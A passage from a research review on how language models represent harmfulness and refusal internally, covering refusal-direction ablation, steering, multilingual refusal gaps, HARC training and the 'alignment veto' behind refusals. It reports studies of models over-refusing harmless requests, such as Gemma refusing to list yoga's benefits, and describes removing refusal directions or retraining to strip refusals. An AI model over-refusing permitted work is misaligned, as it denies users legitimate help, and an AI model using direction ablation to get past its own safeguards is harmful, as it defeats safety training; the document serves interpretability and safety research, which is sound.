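How researchers choose the pairs may matter too. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compares DPO on pairs judged by a text classifier with DPO on pairs judged by probes of the model's own activity. It suggests that probe-based judging may keep toxicity detectable inside the model, because learning to tell the two answers apart then depends on the features the probes read. Lee and colleagues used their probe to produce the toxic half of every pair, so their GPT-2 may have kept a clearer representation of toxicity than a model trained on ordinary human preferences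 would.

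## Recognising harm and refusing it

GPT2-medium only continued texts, and preference training made its continuations milder. A chat model has to answer some requests and refuse others, for instance by explaining how to bake a cake but not how to build a bomb. To do this, it needs an internal signal that a request is harmful and a mechanism that turns the signal into a refusal. Researchers first looked for refusal inside the model, and only later asked whether the signal of harm was separate from refusal.

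### One direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In a chat model's prompt, a few template tokens follow the user's last word to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. At each of these tokens and in every layer, the researchers took the difference between the model's average activity on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. Each difference is a candidate direction, so a model with five template tokens and 32 layers yields 160. They tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

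They then tested each model on 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which it normally refused. When they removed the activity along the direction (exact removal, with $\alpha = 1$), refusal rates fell sharply. When they added the direction during 100 harmless requests, the models refused them. Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction barely affected general ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9 before.

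Refusal in these models therefore depends on activity along one direction. Once the models stopped refusing, they wrote relevant answers, so safety training had not removed their ability to write them. The experiment does not show whether they still recognised the requests as harmful. Arditi and colleagues found the direction by comparing harmful instructions, nearly all of which the models refused, with harmless ones, which they answered. The direction could therefore represent harmfulness or the decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues say that its meaning is unclear and that it might represent harm or danger. The yoga answer fits both readings, since Gemma may have come to treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have started a refusal and then added the reason that usually follows.

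A one-line model shows why counting refusals can't settle this. Let $H$ be the strength of a harm signal, $w$ the strength of its link to refusal, and $b$ everything else that pushes towards or away from refusing. The model refuses when

$$r = wH + b > 0.$$

Raising $H$ or directly raising $r$ produces refusals, and lowering either prevents them. To tell $H$ from $r$, we need harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse, harmless prompts that it does refuse, or another output that depends on $H$ but not on $r$.

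### Two tokens, two signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used both approaches on chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They measured the models' activity at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, where the chat template ends. A model has the whole request available at both tokens.

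Chat models make mistakes in both directions, answering some harmful requests and refusing some harmless ones. The researchers averaged the activity over harmful requests that a model refused and over harmless ones that it answered. They then checked which average the mistakes resembled. In one version of the comparison, activity $h$ gets the score

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}).$$

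| Type of mistake | Score if the token encodes harm | Score if it encodes refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Positive | Negative |
| Harmless request, refused | Negative | Positive |

The harm pattern appeared at the end of the instruction, and the refusal pattern appeared at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before them, but only the last token of the instruction showed the harm pattern in every model. Even when a model answered a harmful request, its internal activity at that token still grouped the request with other harmful ones.

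They point out that the pattern at the end of the prompt could also arise if the activity there tracks harm and the model misjudged whether the requests it got wrong were harmful. To test this, they took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, as the one-line model predicts.

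What separated them was a question added after the request: could this prompt cause harm? The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

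The harmfulness direction makes a model refuse ordinary requests, but here it makes the model say "Certainly". A direction that only triggered refusal would not do both, so this is good evidence that the harmfulness direction encodes information about harm.

The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret, because "No" is both a word of refusal and the correct answer about the cake. With the bomb, the refusal direction turned "Certainly" into "No". It is much more likely that the direction favours words of refusal whatever the question is than that the model now considered a bomb harmless. If so, the direction could also hide a change in how the model judged the cake. In a comment on the LessWrong post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader made the related objection that a model that truly refused would decline to answer the question. The researchers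 replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name, and that the direction seems to elicit refusal words directly, in whatever form fits the context.

### Is it harm or just the word "bomb"?

The last token of an instruction often hints at whether the request is harmful. If harmful requests tend to end in "bomb" and harmless ones in "cake", the difference between their average activations at that token may mostly encode those words rather than harmfulness. Steering doesn't fully rule this out, because pushing a request about cake towards "bomb" could also change the model's answer to "Certainly".

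A better test varies harm and wording independently. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) did this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 120 prompts for each combination of harmful or harmless content with or without alarming words. When the alarming words were removed from harmful prompts, the model still refused 100% of them, and a harm probe's score was practically unchanged (0.982 and 0.983). In a regression predicting refusal from both factors, harm had a coefficient of 5.12 and alarming wording 2.20. This small model evidently responds to more than vocabulary, although vocabulary also affects whether it refuses.

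The same experiment shows how a low cosine can mislead. An earlier analysis in the study compared a harm direction with a refusal direction on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes many harmless questions with alarming words. The model refused many of the harmless prompts because of their keywords, and those refusals made the two directions less similar. Their cosine was about 0.1, the same as in Llama 2. The study initially concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, but later dropped the claim. A cosine of 0.1 therefore can't establish that harm and refusal are separate, and the main evidence for two signals is the mistakes and the steering tests.

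### What happens to the harm signal when refusal fails

Zhao and colleagues also retrained models to accept harmful requests. The models went from refusing these requests to accepting them, but the training had very little effect on the harm signal, so they could still detect harm.

Zhao and colleagues then built a classifier from the harm signal alone. They report that it correctly classified 75% of the persuasively worded harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe requests, correctly classified 17.8%. Qwen2 therefore contained useful information about these requests that did not lead it to refuse them.

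This supports the routing account much more directly than the refusal direction does. Removing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing, but the same would happen if one signal served for both harm and refusal, or if training had left the model with only a switch for refusals. The routing account predicts more specifically that a model can still detect harm when it doesn't refuse, and that changing what it detects will change its response. Zhao and colleagues found both. An offset that shifts every prompt alike would not easily explain why a model refuses a harmless request that it internally groups with other harmless ones.

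This evidence covers only the recognition of harm, not knowledge of how to cause it. Retraining a model to accept harmful requests is also the reverse of alignment training. The evidence makes it plausible that alignment training also changes the link between recognising harm and refusing it, but we can't tell from a finished chat model which stage of training created that link.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for the link between recognising harm and refusing in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Some features related to refusal appeared in all seven categories of harmful request, and others in only some. The shared features controlled refusal more strongly, even within a single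 category. The others seemed to represent particular harms, such as violence or drugs.

Suppressing harm features also suppressed the refusal features, at a rate of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random features. It also lowered the probability that the answer began with "I", as in "I cannot", by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features. In the one-line model, this corresponds to $r$ falling when $H$ is lowered.

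A model's refusals may depend on only a small part of what it recognises. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activity between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3, starting with a harm direction alone and then including more of the model's representation of moral content. Swapping more of this representation had a larger effect on the model's judgements of right and wrong, but it affected refusals no more than swapping the harm direction alone. About three quarters of what drove the refusals lay outside the moral representation. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusals depended on broad moral content. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive.

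Arditi and colleagues left open whether a model can still distinguish right from wrong after its refusal direction is removed. It can in at least one model, OLMo-3. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero, but a probe could still detect moral content perfectly, and the model's score on moral judgement was almost the same (0.73 and 0.75).

### Cones of directions

If refusal really depended on a single direction, a search for others should find nothing. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for directions that produce refusals when added, prevent them when removed, and leave answers to harmless requests alone. They found whole regions of such directions. Each region is a cone:

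$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The $b_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another. With $b_1 = (1,0)$ and $b_2 = (0,1)$, the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, so it contains $(0.6, 0.8)$ but not $(0.6, -0.8)$. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger Qwen models seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones.

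A five-dimensional cone doesn't necessarily mean five mechanisms, because directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers. Suppose the activity is $(a, b)$ and the next layer adds $\max(0, a)$ to the second number. That layer turns $(2, 1)$ into $(2, 3)$. If we first set $a$ to 0, it gives $(0, 1)$, so removing activity along the first axis also reduces activity along the second. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect in real models. They therefore defined two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the activity's cosine with the other unchanged in every layer.

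Several directions passed this stricter test. Removing any one of them lowered refusal more than removing a random direction did, though directions found later in the search had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together lowered refusal further, which suggests that they don't all act on the same mechanism.

The search was biased because every direction had to produce the same target answers, which the researchers had generated using the original refusal direction. They acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the directions could be. Optimisation could also find a pathway that can control refusal but is normally dormant. However, the researchers showed that changes to a prompt can alter the activity along one of the independent directions, so ordinary input can affect at least that one.

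The cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found weaken the claim that refusal has a single direction, but not the claim that harm and refusal have separate signals. Adding Zhao's harmfulness direction also produces refusals, so that direction meets part of the definition of a refusal direction. Some directions in a cone could represent a model's recognition of harm, and others its decision to refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues did not try to distinguish the two.

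### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as lacking an ability the user assumes they have or getting a question too incomplete to answer. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, collected 11 sets of prompts covering safety, missing abilities, missing information and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. They computed a separate direction for each set in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

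In Gemma, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals over missing abilities or information. Yet steering along almost any of these directions had the same overall effect of increasing refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that each model refused 50% of each kind before steering. At the reported strengths, most directions raised both rates above 90%. Steering towards refusals of hate speech, for example, made Gemma refuse all 200 prompts.

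Some of this similarity comes from strong steering, because when a model refuses everything, we can't see which requests a direction would have affected first. The wording of the refusals still differed. Directions from requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't human, and directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

Simple geometry can reconcile different directions with a common effect. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part of length $c$ and a part of its own of length $s$, all at right angles. The cosine between any two directions is then

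$$\frac{c^2}{c^2 + s^2},$$

which is 0.5 when $c = s$. Adding any of the directions also adds the shared part, and with enough strength that part alone will trigger a refusal. Removing one direction takes out only half of the activity along the shared part, so many refusals should persist.

Removing one category's direction worked poorly across categories. On harmful prompts pooled from all the sets, it prevented at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals and 39.1% of Llama's, whereas removing a direction computed from a mixture of the sets prevented 81.1% and 69.5%. Qwen was less consistent, since removing one category's direction prevented 73.5% of its refusals. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues also found a small number of features common to the 11 sets and many that appeared in only one or a few.

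They measured just before the model's answer, where Zhao and colleagues had found a representation of refusal but not of harm, so the shared core is probably closer to $r$ than to $H$. Plausibly, a model detects several reasons to decline and routes them to a common response, whose wording still depends on the reason.

Models can also recognise a reason to decline and still answer when no harm is involved. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* studied impossible questions, such as asking for the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. In models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated answerable questions from impossible ones, but the models often answered the impossible ones anyway. The study attributes this to a poor match between the recognition signal and the pathways that produce safety refusals.

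### One harm signal in six languages

Many models refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. If they fail to detect harm in the other language, the harm signal should be missing or different there. If they detect the harm but don't route the signal to refusal, the signal should be much the same in both languages, and the difference should appear in later processing.

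Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied how Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages, recognises and refuses harmful requests. They used 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle of the network, the harm direction from English had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those from the Indian languages. The Indian-language directions had a similarity of 0.95 with one another. The change in activity that accompanied a refusal was largest near the output, and it was almost at right angles to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10.

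To test whether the harm signal affects refusal, Kompella and Mahajan added it at every step while the model wrote answers in the Indian languages. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful ones. The effect was strong up to layer 10 of the 19 and much weaker after layer 12, so whether the model refuses seems to be settled around those layers. Adding the signal during a single pass had no effect on the output, so they concluded that this model builds up a refusal gradually as it writes.

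They also found a difference between languages later in the model. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers have 128 small networks, or experts, and use only six for each token. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. The English list shared five to seven experts with each Indian language's list at layer 11, but at most two at the last layer, about what chance would give. A common signal therefore passes through largely different experts in each language before it reaches the output.

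Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure of detection, but their results support only a weaker conclusion, because cosine similarity measures the direction of a signal but not its strength. The English harm signal had a length of 37.4, against 22 to 25 for the other languages, and probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. In the one-line model, a Hindi request could avoid refusal because either $w$ or $H$ is smaller in Hindi. Adding more of the harm signal would restore refusals in both cases, so a sharper test would raise the Hindi signal only to its English level. If refusals then became as common as in English, weak detection would explain the gap. Any remaining gap would suggest that the link, $w$, is weaker in Hindi.

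A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a similar gap, answering 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. Its experts also overlapped in the middle layers and diverged by the end. But it was not a reasoning model, so its results couldn't test the claim that refusal builds up during writing. Shared detection may not extend to every language. The probes in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) could detect harm from three other models' activity in most of the 18 languages tested, but were close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

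### Training harm and refusal together

If a model fails to refuse because its harm signal doesn't trigger refusal, training that raises the two together should help, but it should do little for requests in which the model detects no harm. *HARC* ("harmfulness and refusal coupling"; Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

They first followed the harm and refusal directions through the layers. In Llama, the two were closely aligned around layer 12 and separated only in the later layers, so whether they look like one signal or two depends partly on which layer is measured. They also looked at the activity while the models were writing. For some disguised requests, the harm signal was low at the end of the prompt but appeared once a model had begun a harmful answer, usually too late to stop it.

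HARC trains on this activity directly. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activity at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activity after the template and the refusal direction. For harmful requests, the loss is

$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $m$ is a target level. With $m = 0.3$, a request with $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.5$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$ has a loss of 0.2, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive value of either cosine. Similar terms apply to the activity during the answer. The full objective also includes ordinary training on refusals and a penalty for changing the model's output on harmless requests.

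The next table compares HARC with supervised fine-tuning on the same data and with DPO on a different set of preference pairs. The first column gives the share of disguised harmful requests each model answered, averaged over four kinds of disguise. The second gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest prompts it refused.

| Model and training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
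|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| DPO | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC reduced both harmful answers and mistaken refusals, while the other methods made the model safer but increased mistaken refusals. With HARC, refusal depended more on harm and less on other triggers. However, HARC penalised changes to the model's answers to harmless requests and supervised fine-tuning did not, which could account for some of HARC's advantage in the right-hand column.

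Whether HARC couples the harmfulness and refusal signals is also debatable. No term in the loss contains both cosines, so training raises each signal separately on the same requests. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. The two directions did become more alike in the trained layers, but strengthening each signal separately could also explain why the model resists disguised requests, since hiding one signal would no longer be enough. One could test this by adding the harmfulness direction to the model's activations before and after HARC training and comparing how much the refusal signal rises. If training strengthened the link, the refusal signal would rise more afterwards.

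The prediction about undetected harm held up fairly well. One kind of disguise left almost no trace of harm in the models' activity at the end of the prompt. HARC lowered the share of these requests that Llama answered only from 35% to 29%, but cut it to 6% or less for each of the other three kinds. Chua and colleagues conclude that their method amplifies a model's existing recognition of harm but can't create it. A short retraining on harmful examples undid the change HARC made.

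## The same model before and after post-training

To find out which stage of training gave a chat model its harm signal, its refusals or the link between them, researchers run the same tests on the pretrained model and on the version that post-training made from it. Comparing finished models from two developers, A and B, is no substitute. If $P$ is what pretraining contributed to some measurement and $T$ is what post-training added, the comparison gives

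$$(P_A + T_A) - (P_B + T_B) = (P_A - P_B) + (T_A - T_B),$$

and nothing in the result separates the two brackets. If A refuses a question that B answers, A's developer may have trained it to refuse, or B may simply have read more about the subject.

Internal directions are even harder to compare across developers. Each developer starts from different random weights, so the 500th number in one model's residual stream doesn't correspond to the 500th in another's, and the cosine similarity between directions from the two models is meaningless. Post-training starts from the pretrained weights and usually changes them only a little, so the 500th number before post-training still corresponds to the 500th after it.

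### Facts, truth and refusal

Du and colleagues compared the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their chat versions, and with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning. To locate stored facts, they had each model label statements TRUE or FALSE, using pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". As the model processed the false statement, they replaced its activations with those from the true one, at one layer and token position at a time, and measured how far each replacement moved the answer towards TRUE. In Llama, the resulting maps for the pretrained and chat models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

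Those correlations probably overstate the similarity. Du and colleagues set the weaker half of each map's range to zero before computing them, so many entries match automatically. Any model also has to process the city and the country before it can answer, so an unrelated model might produce a similar map. Copying activity between the two versions is a stricter test. Copying from the pretrained model into the post-trained one almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed.

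The model's internal representation of truthfulness changed very little. The researchers took the difference between a model's average activity on true and on false statements, and used this direction as a probe to classify statements as true or false. On statements about cities, the direction from the pretrained Llama classified the chat model's activity correctly 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the chat model's own direction. The two directions also worked about equally well for flipping the chat model's answers between TRUE and FALSE.

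The refusal directions had very low similarity. The next table shows how many of 100 harmful requests Llama's chat version refused after the researchers removed each direction, and how many of 100 harmless requests it refused after they added it.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
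| Chat model itself | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Pretrained model | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. They suggest that a later stage of preference training may explain why the fine-tuned version responds more readily than Meta's chat model to the pretrained direction, which made the fine-tuned version refuse 85% of harmless requests. But the two models were trained separately from the same pretrained model, and the fine-tuned version used a different developer's data, so the difference between them can't be attributed to a particular training stage.

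The way the directions were measured may also account for part of the low similarity. For each version of Llama, the researchers kept whichever layer and token position worked best. They took the chat model's direction from the last token of the prompt and the pretrained model's from three tokens earlier. Zhao and colleagues had found harm and refusal at different tokens, so the two directions may represent different things. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, where both directions come from the same layer and the last token, removing the pretrained direction cut the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%. This removed most refusals, though Du and colleagues count it as a failed transfer. In Gemma-2-9B, where the positions also match, refusals fell only from 98% to 87%.

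### Pretrained models that already refuse

A pretrained model can have a refusal direction because some pretrained models refuse harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen-1.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-1-7B. On average, the pretrained versions refused 48% of these requests and the chat versions refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests.

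They then tested the chat models' directions in the pretrained models. Adding a direction made the pretrained models refuse over 88% of harmful requests, and removing it practically eliminated refusals in pretrained Qwen and Gemma. In Gemma, directions therefore transfer well from the chat model to the pretrained one but poorly the other way.

This one-way transfer implies that the later layers of the pretrained model can already turn activity along the chat model's direction into a refusal. It doesn't require post-training to have changed those layers, or the direction they respond to. Suppose a model's activity is $(H, f)$, where $H$ is 1 for a harmful request and $f$ is a flag that produces a refusal whenever it exceeds 0.5. Harmless requests give $(0, 0)$. Before post-training, one harmful request in five sets the flag to 1; afterwards, they all do. The average differences between harmful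 and harmless requests are then

$$r_{\text{pre}} = (1,\, 0.2), \qquad r_{\text{post}} = (1,\, 1).$$

Adding $r_{\text{post}}$ to a harmless request gives $f = 1$, so both versions refuse. Adding $r_{\text{pre}}$ gives $f = 0.2$, and neither version refuses. In the post-trained version, removing the activity along $r_{\text{pre}}$ from a harmful request leaves $f$ at about 0.77, still enough for a refusal, while removing the activity along $r_{\text{post}}$ leaves $f$ at 0. So $r_{\text{post}}$ works in the earlier version, but $r_{\text{pre}}$ doesn't work in the post-trained one, even though training changed only how often harm sets the flag. This is the change the routing account describes. The toy model can't explain everything, since the cosine between its two directions is 0.83, much higher than in Llama.

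It is less clear where the pretrained models' refusals come from. Qwen-1.5 and Gemma-2 came out after ChatGPT, so their training text may contain chatbot refusals. Readers commenting on the post by Kissane and colleagues said that Gemma-2's developers had filtered its pretraining text for unsafe content and that Qwen2's developers had included instruction data in its pretraining text. A "pretrained" model may therefore already have had some alignment training, in which case comparing it with its chat version would understate the effect of that training.

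LLaMA-1-7B mostly avoids this problem because its web text dates from before November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. Removing the refusal direction had little effect on it, although the same technique worked on its chat version. Pythia-12B, another early model, refused 13%. Models seem able to learn some form of refusal from ordinary text, where people also decline requests. In LLaMA-1, however, post-training apparently created a new refusal mechanism instead of strengthening the existing one.

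Models also seem to be able to recognise harm before post-training. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes training pretrained models only on responses, without the requests that prompted them. The models learned from the responses when to refuse, and could then recognise and reject unsafe requests. This training never paired a harmful request with a refusal, so it couldn't have directly taught the models which requests were harmful.

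### Features that seem new

All these comparisons start from a concept that the researchers chose. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for differences without such a choice. It works like a sparse autoencoder, but learns one dictionary of features for both versions of a model. Each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j$ on a given text and a separate direction in each version. Leaving out constant terms,

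$$h^{\text{pre}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{pre}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

If $d_j^{\text{pre}}$ has zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. If $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ has zero length, post-training may have removed the feature.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that a length of zero can be an artefact. The original training method penalises long directions. Suppose a concept has strength 0.4 in the pretrained model and 1 in the chat model, and that the crosscoder chooses a length $d \ge 0$ for each by minimising

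$$(0.4 - d)^2 + d \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1 - d)^2 + d.$$

The first is smallest at $d = 0$ and the second at $d = 0.5$. The concept therefore looks new, although the pretrained model already had it at 40% of its later strength. A crosscoder can also represent one concept twice, once for each version of the model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, each supposedly exclusive to one version, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

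To detect these errors, they measured how well each "chat-only" feature explained the pretrained model's activity. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the original method produced 3,176 such features, most of which were artefacts. Another training method largely avoided the problem by keeping only the strongest features in each batch of text, without penalising vector length. It still found features specific to the chat model, including one for false information, one for personal questions and several that respond to different reasons for refusing.

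New refusal features fit the routing account, since they could be part of the link between detection and response. A new feature for false information looks more like reshaping, because it suggests that the chat model represents something the pretrained model didn't, at least in that layer. Minder and colleagues mainly studied features that post-training added, so their results provide little evidence about removal.

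### Answers behind a refusal

Comparing features can't establish whether a model that refuses a question has an accurate answer to it. To look for such answers, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Of the models, 3 were only pretrained, 6 were partway through post-training and 17 had finished it. The researchers classed 29 of the questions as sensitive because safety training often targets their subjects, such as homosexuality and domestic violence.

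The answers are numbers on a scale, so a refusal still leaves something to measure, namely the probability that the model gave each digit before it began to refuse. Zahraei and colleagues kept only the digits on the scale, rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, and took the average answer $\hat y$. They scored it against the survey average $y$ for the country:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\hat y - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

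Suppose a model starts a refusal with probability 90% and assigns probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5% and 2% to the digits 1 to 4. Rescaling the digit probabilities to sum to 100% gives 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%, with an average answer of 2.8. If the survey average is 3.0, the score is $1 - 0.2/3$, or about 0.93.

On the sensitive questions, the hidden answers behind refusals scored 0.718 on average, and the answers models gave scored 0.690. The hidden answers were closer to the survey data in 19 of the 23 models with some post-training. Zahraei and colleagues call this the "alignment veto", meaning that the model has formed an accurate answer but safety training blocks it.

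They also followed the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 through its training stages. The right-hand column gives the score of the answers it didn't refuse to give.

| Stage | Sensitive questions refused | Score of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Between the last two stages, refusals nearly doubled while accuracy stayed the same, as one would expect if training blocked answers without making them less accurate. More refusals also change which answers are scored. But on the questions that the smaller OLMo-3 answered at every stage, its score still rose from 0.513 in the pretrained version to 0.581 after DPO.

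In the first row, the pretrained model refused more often than the versions after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which fits poorly with the claim that post-training adds the veto. However, a classifier counted these refusals, and some may be rambling non-answers rather than refusals.

### Whether the hidden-answer score is fair

The comparison between 0.718 and 0.690 favours the refusals because they are scored on the model's average answer, while written answers are scored individually. Suppose a model gives 1 and 4 equal probability, and the survey average is 2.5. Either written answer would score 0.5, but the model's average of 2.5 would score 1, even though an even split doesn't show cultural knowledge.

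Zahraei and colleagues also report a fairer comparison, which uses averages on both sides and compares answers to the same question. Hidden answers still scored higher on the sensitive questions, by 0.025 ($p = 0.025$), and slightly lower on moderately sensitive ones. When they compared whole distributions of answers, the hidden ones were closer to the survey data in 11 of 17 models. If each model had an even chance of going either way, a result of 11 or more would occur about one time in six.

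A gap of 0.025 is small compared with the effect of wording. In one model, reversing the labels on the scale changed the score for a question by 0.147 on average, and replacing the digits with letters changed it by 0.099. The reversal also raised the average score by 0.070, nearly three times the gap. The researchers therefore rely only on averages over many questions and models. As further support, they found that the most probable digit matched the model's answer 92.5% of the time, but they could check this only when the model answered. When it refuses, the digits may share only a tiny part of the probability, and the matches on answered questions don't show that this small part is meaningful.

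Mislabelled refusals don't seem to explain the result. Human annotators found a substantive answer in 27% of 500 responses labelled as refusals, often after a long disclaimer. When the researchers excluded responses suspected of being mislabelled from the whole dataset, the gap grew to 0.030. However, a broader set of 222 sensitive questions showed no gap in average scores. Most models' hidden answers also matched the country in the prompt only slightly better than they matched other countries, so they may reflect general knowledge of the region more than knowledge of Algeria or Qatar.

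Rewording the question gives more direct evidence that a model has retained knowledge. When asked to answer as a citizen of Qatar, a version of Tulu-3 refused to say whether it would support a woman as head of government. When Zahraei and colleagues asked how an average Qatari would respond, it chose 2 on a four-point scale, matching the survey average of 2.0. The new wording didn't supply that number. This is a selected example and the match could be chance, but the rewording also lowered the refusal rate on sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6% across all models.

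Interventions on a model's internal activity can increase or decrease refusals, but they provide less evidence about whether an accurate answer is present when the model refuses. Adding a refusal direction to Llama-3.1-8B raised its refusals from 15% to 100% of 20 prompts. Subtracting it lowered refusals to zero, but the model had originally refused only three prompts. In Tulu-3 after DPO, the researchers used questions that the model answered about one country but refused about another. They copied activity from the answering run into the refusing run, and the model then answered in 42 of 48 cases. The copied activity may have included an answer, so this test can't show that the refusing run already contained an accurate one.

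Some of their evidence also lacks a comparison with earlier versions of the model. Probes detected differences between countries in early layers, and the pattern reversed in late ones, but the researchers didn't probe a pretrained model. They also found a feature in Tulu-3 that responds to sensitive questions, and attributed it to DPO. They tested for it after DPO and after the final stage but not after supervised fine-tuning, so the feature may have existed before DPO.

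### Selecting a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose a different account of post-training. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text by many kinds of writer and character, which they call personas. In their view, post-training mainly selects and refines the one that speaks as the assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* treats each training example as evidence about that character. If the training answer to prompt $x$ is $y$, the probability that the assistant is character $c$ becomes

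$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c).$$

Suppose there are only two candidates, a cautious character with probability 0.3 and a candid one with probability 0.7. The cautious one refuses questions about topic A 90% of the time and about topic B 80% of the time. The candid one refuses them 10% and 5% of the time. At first, the assistant refuses questions about topic B with probability $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.05$, or 27.5%. After a single training example in which it refuses a question about topic A, the cautious character's probability rises to 0.79, and refusals on topic B rise to about 65%, although the example didn't mention topic B.

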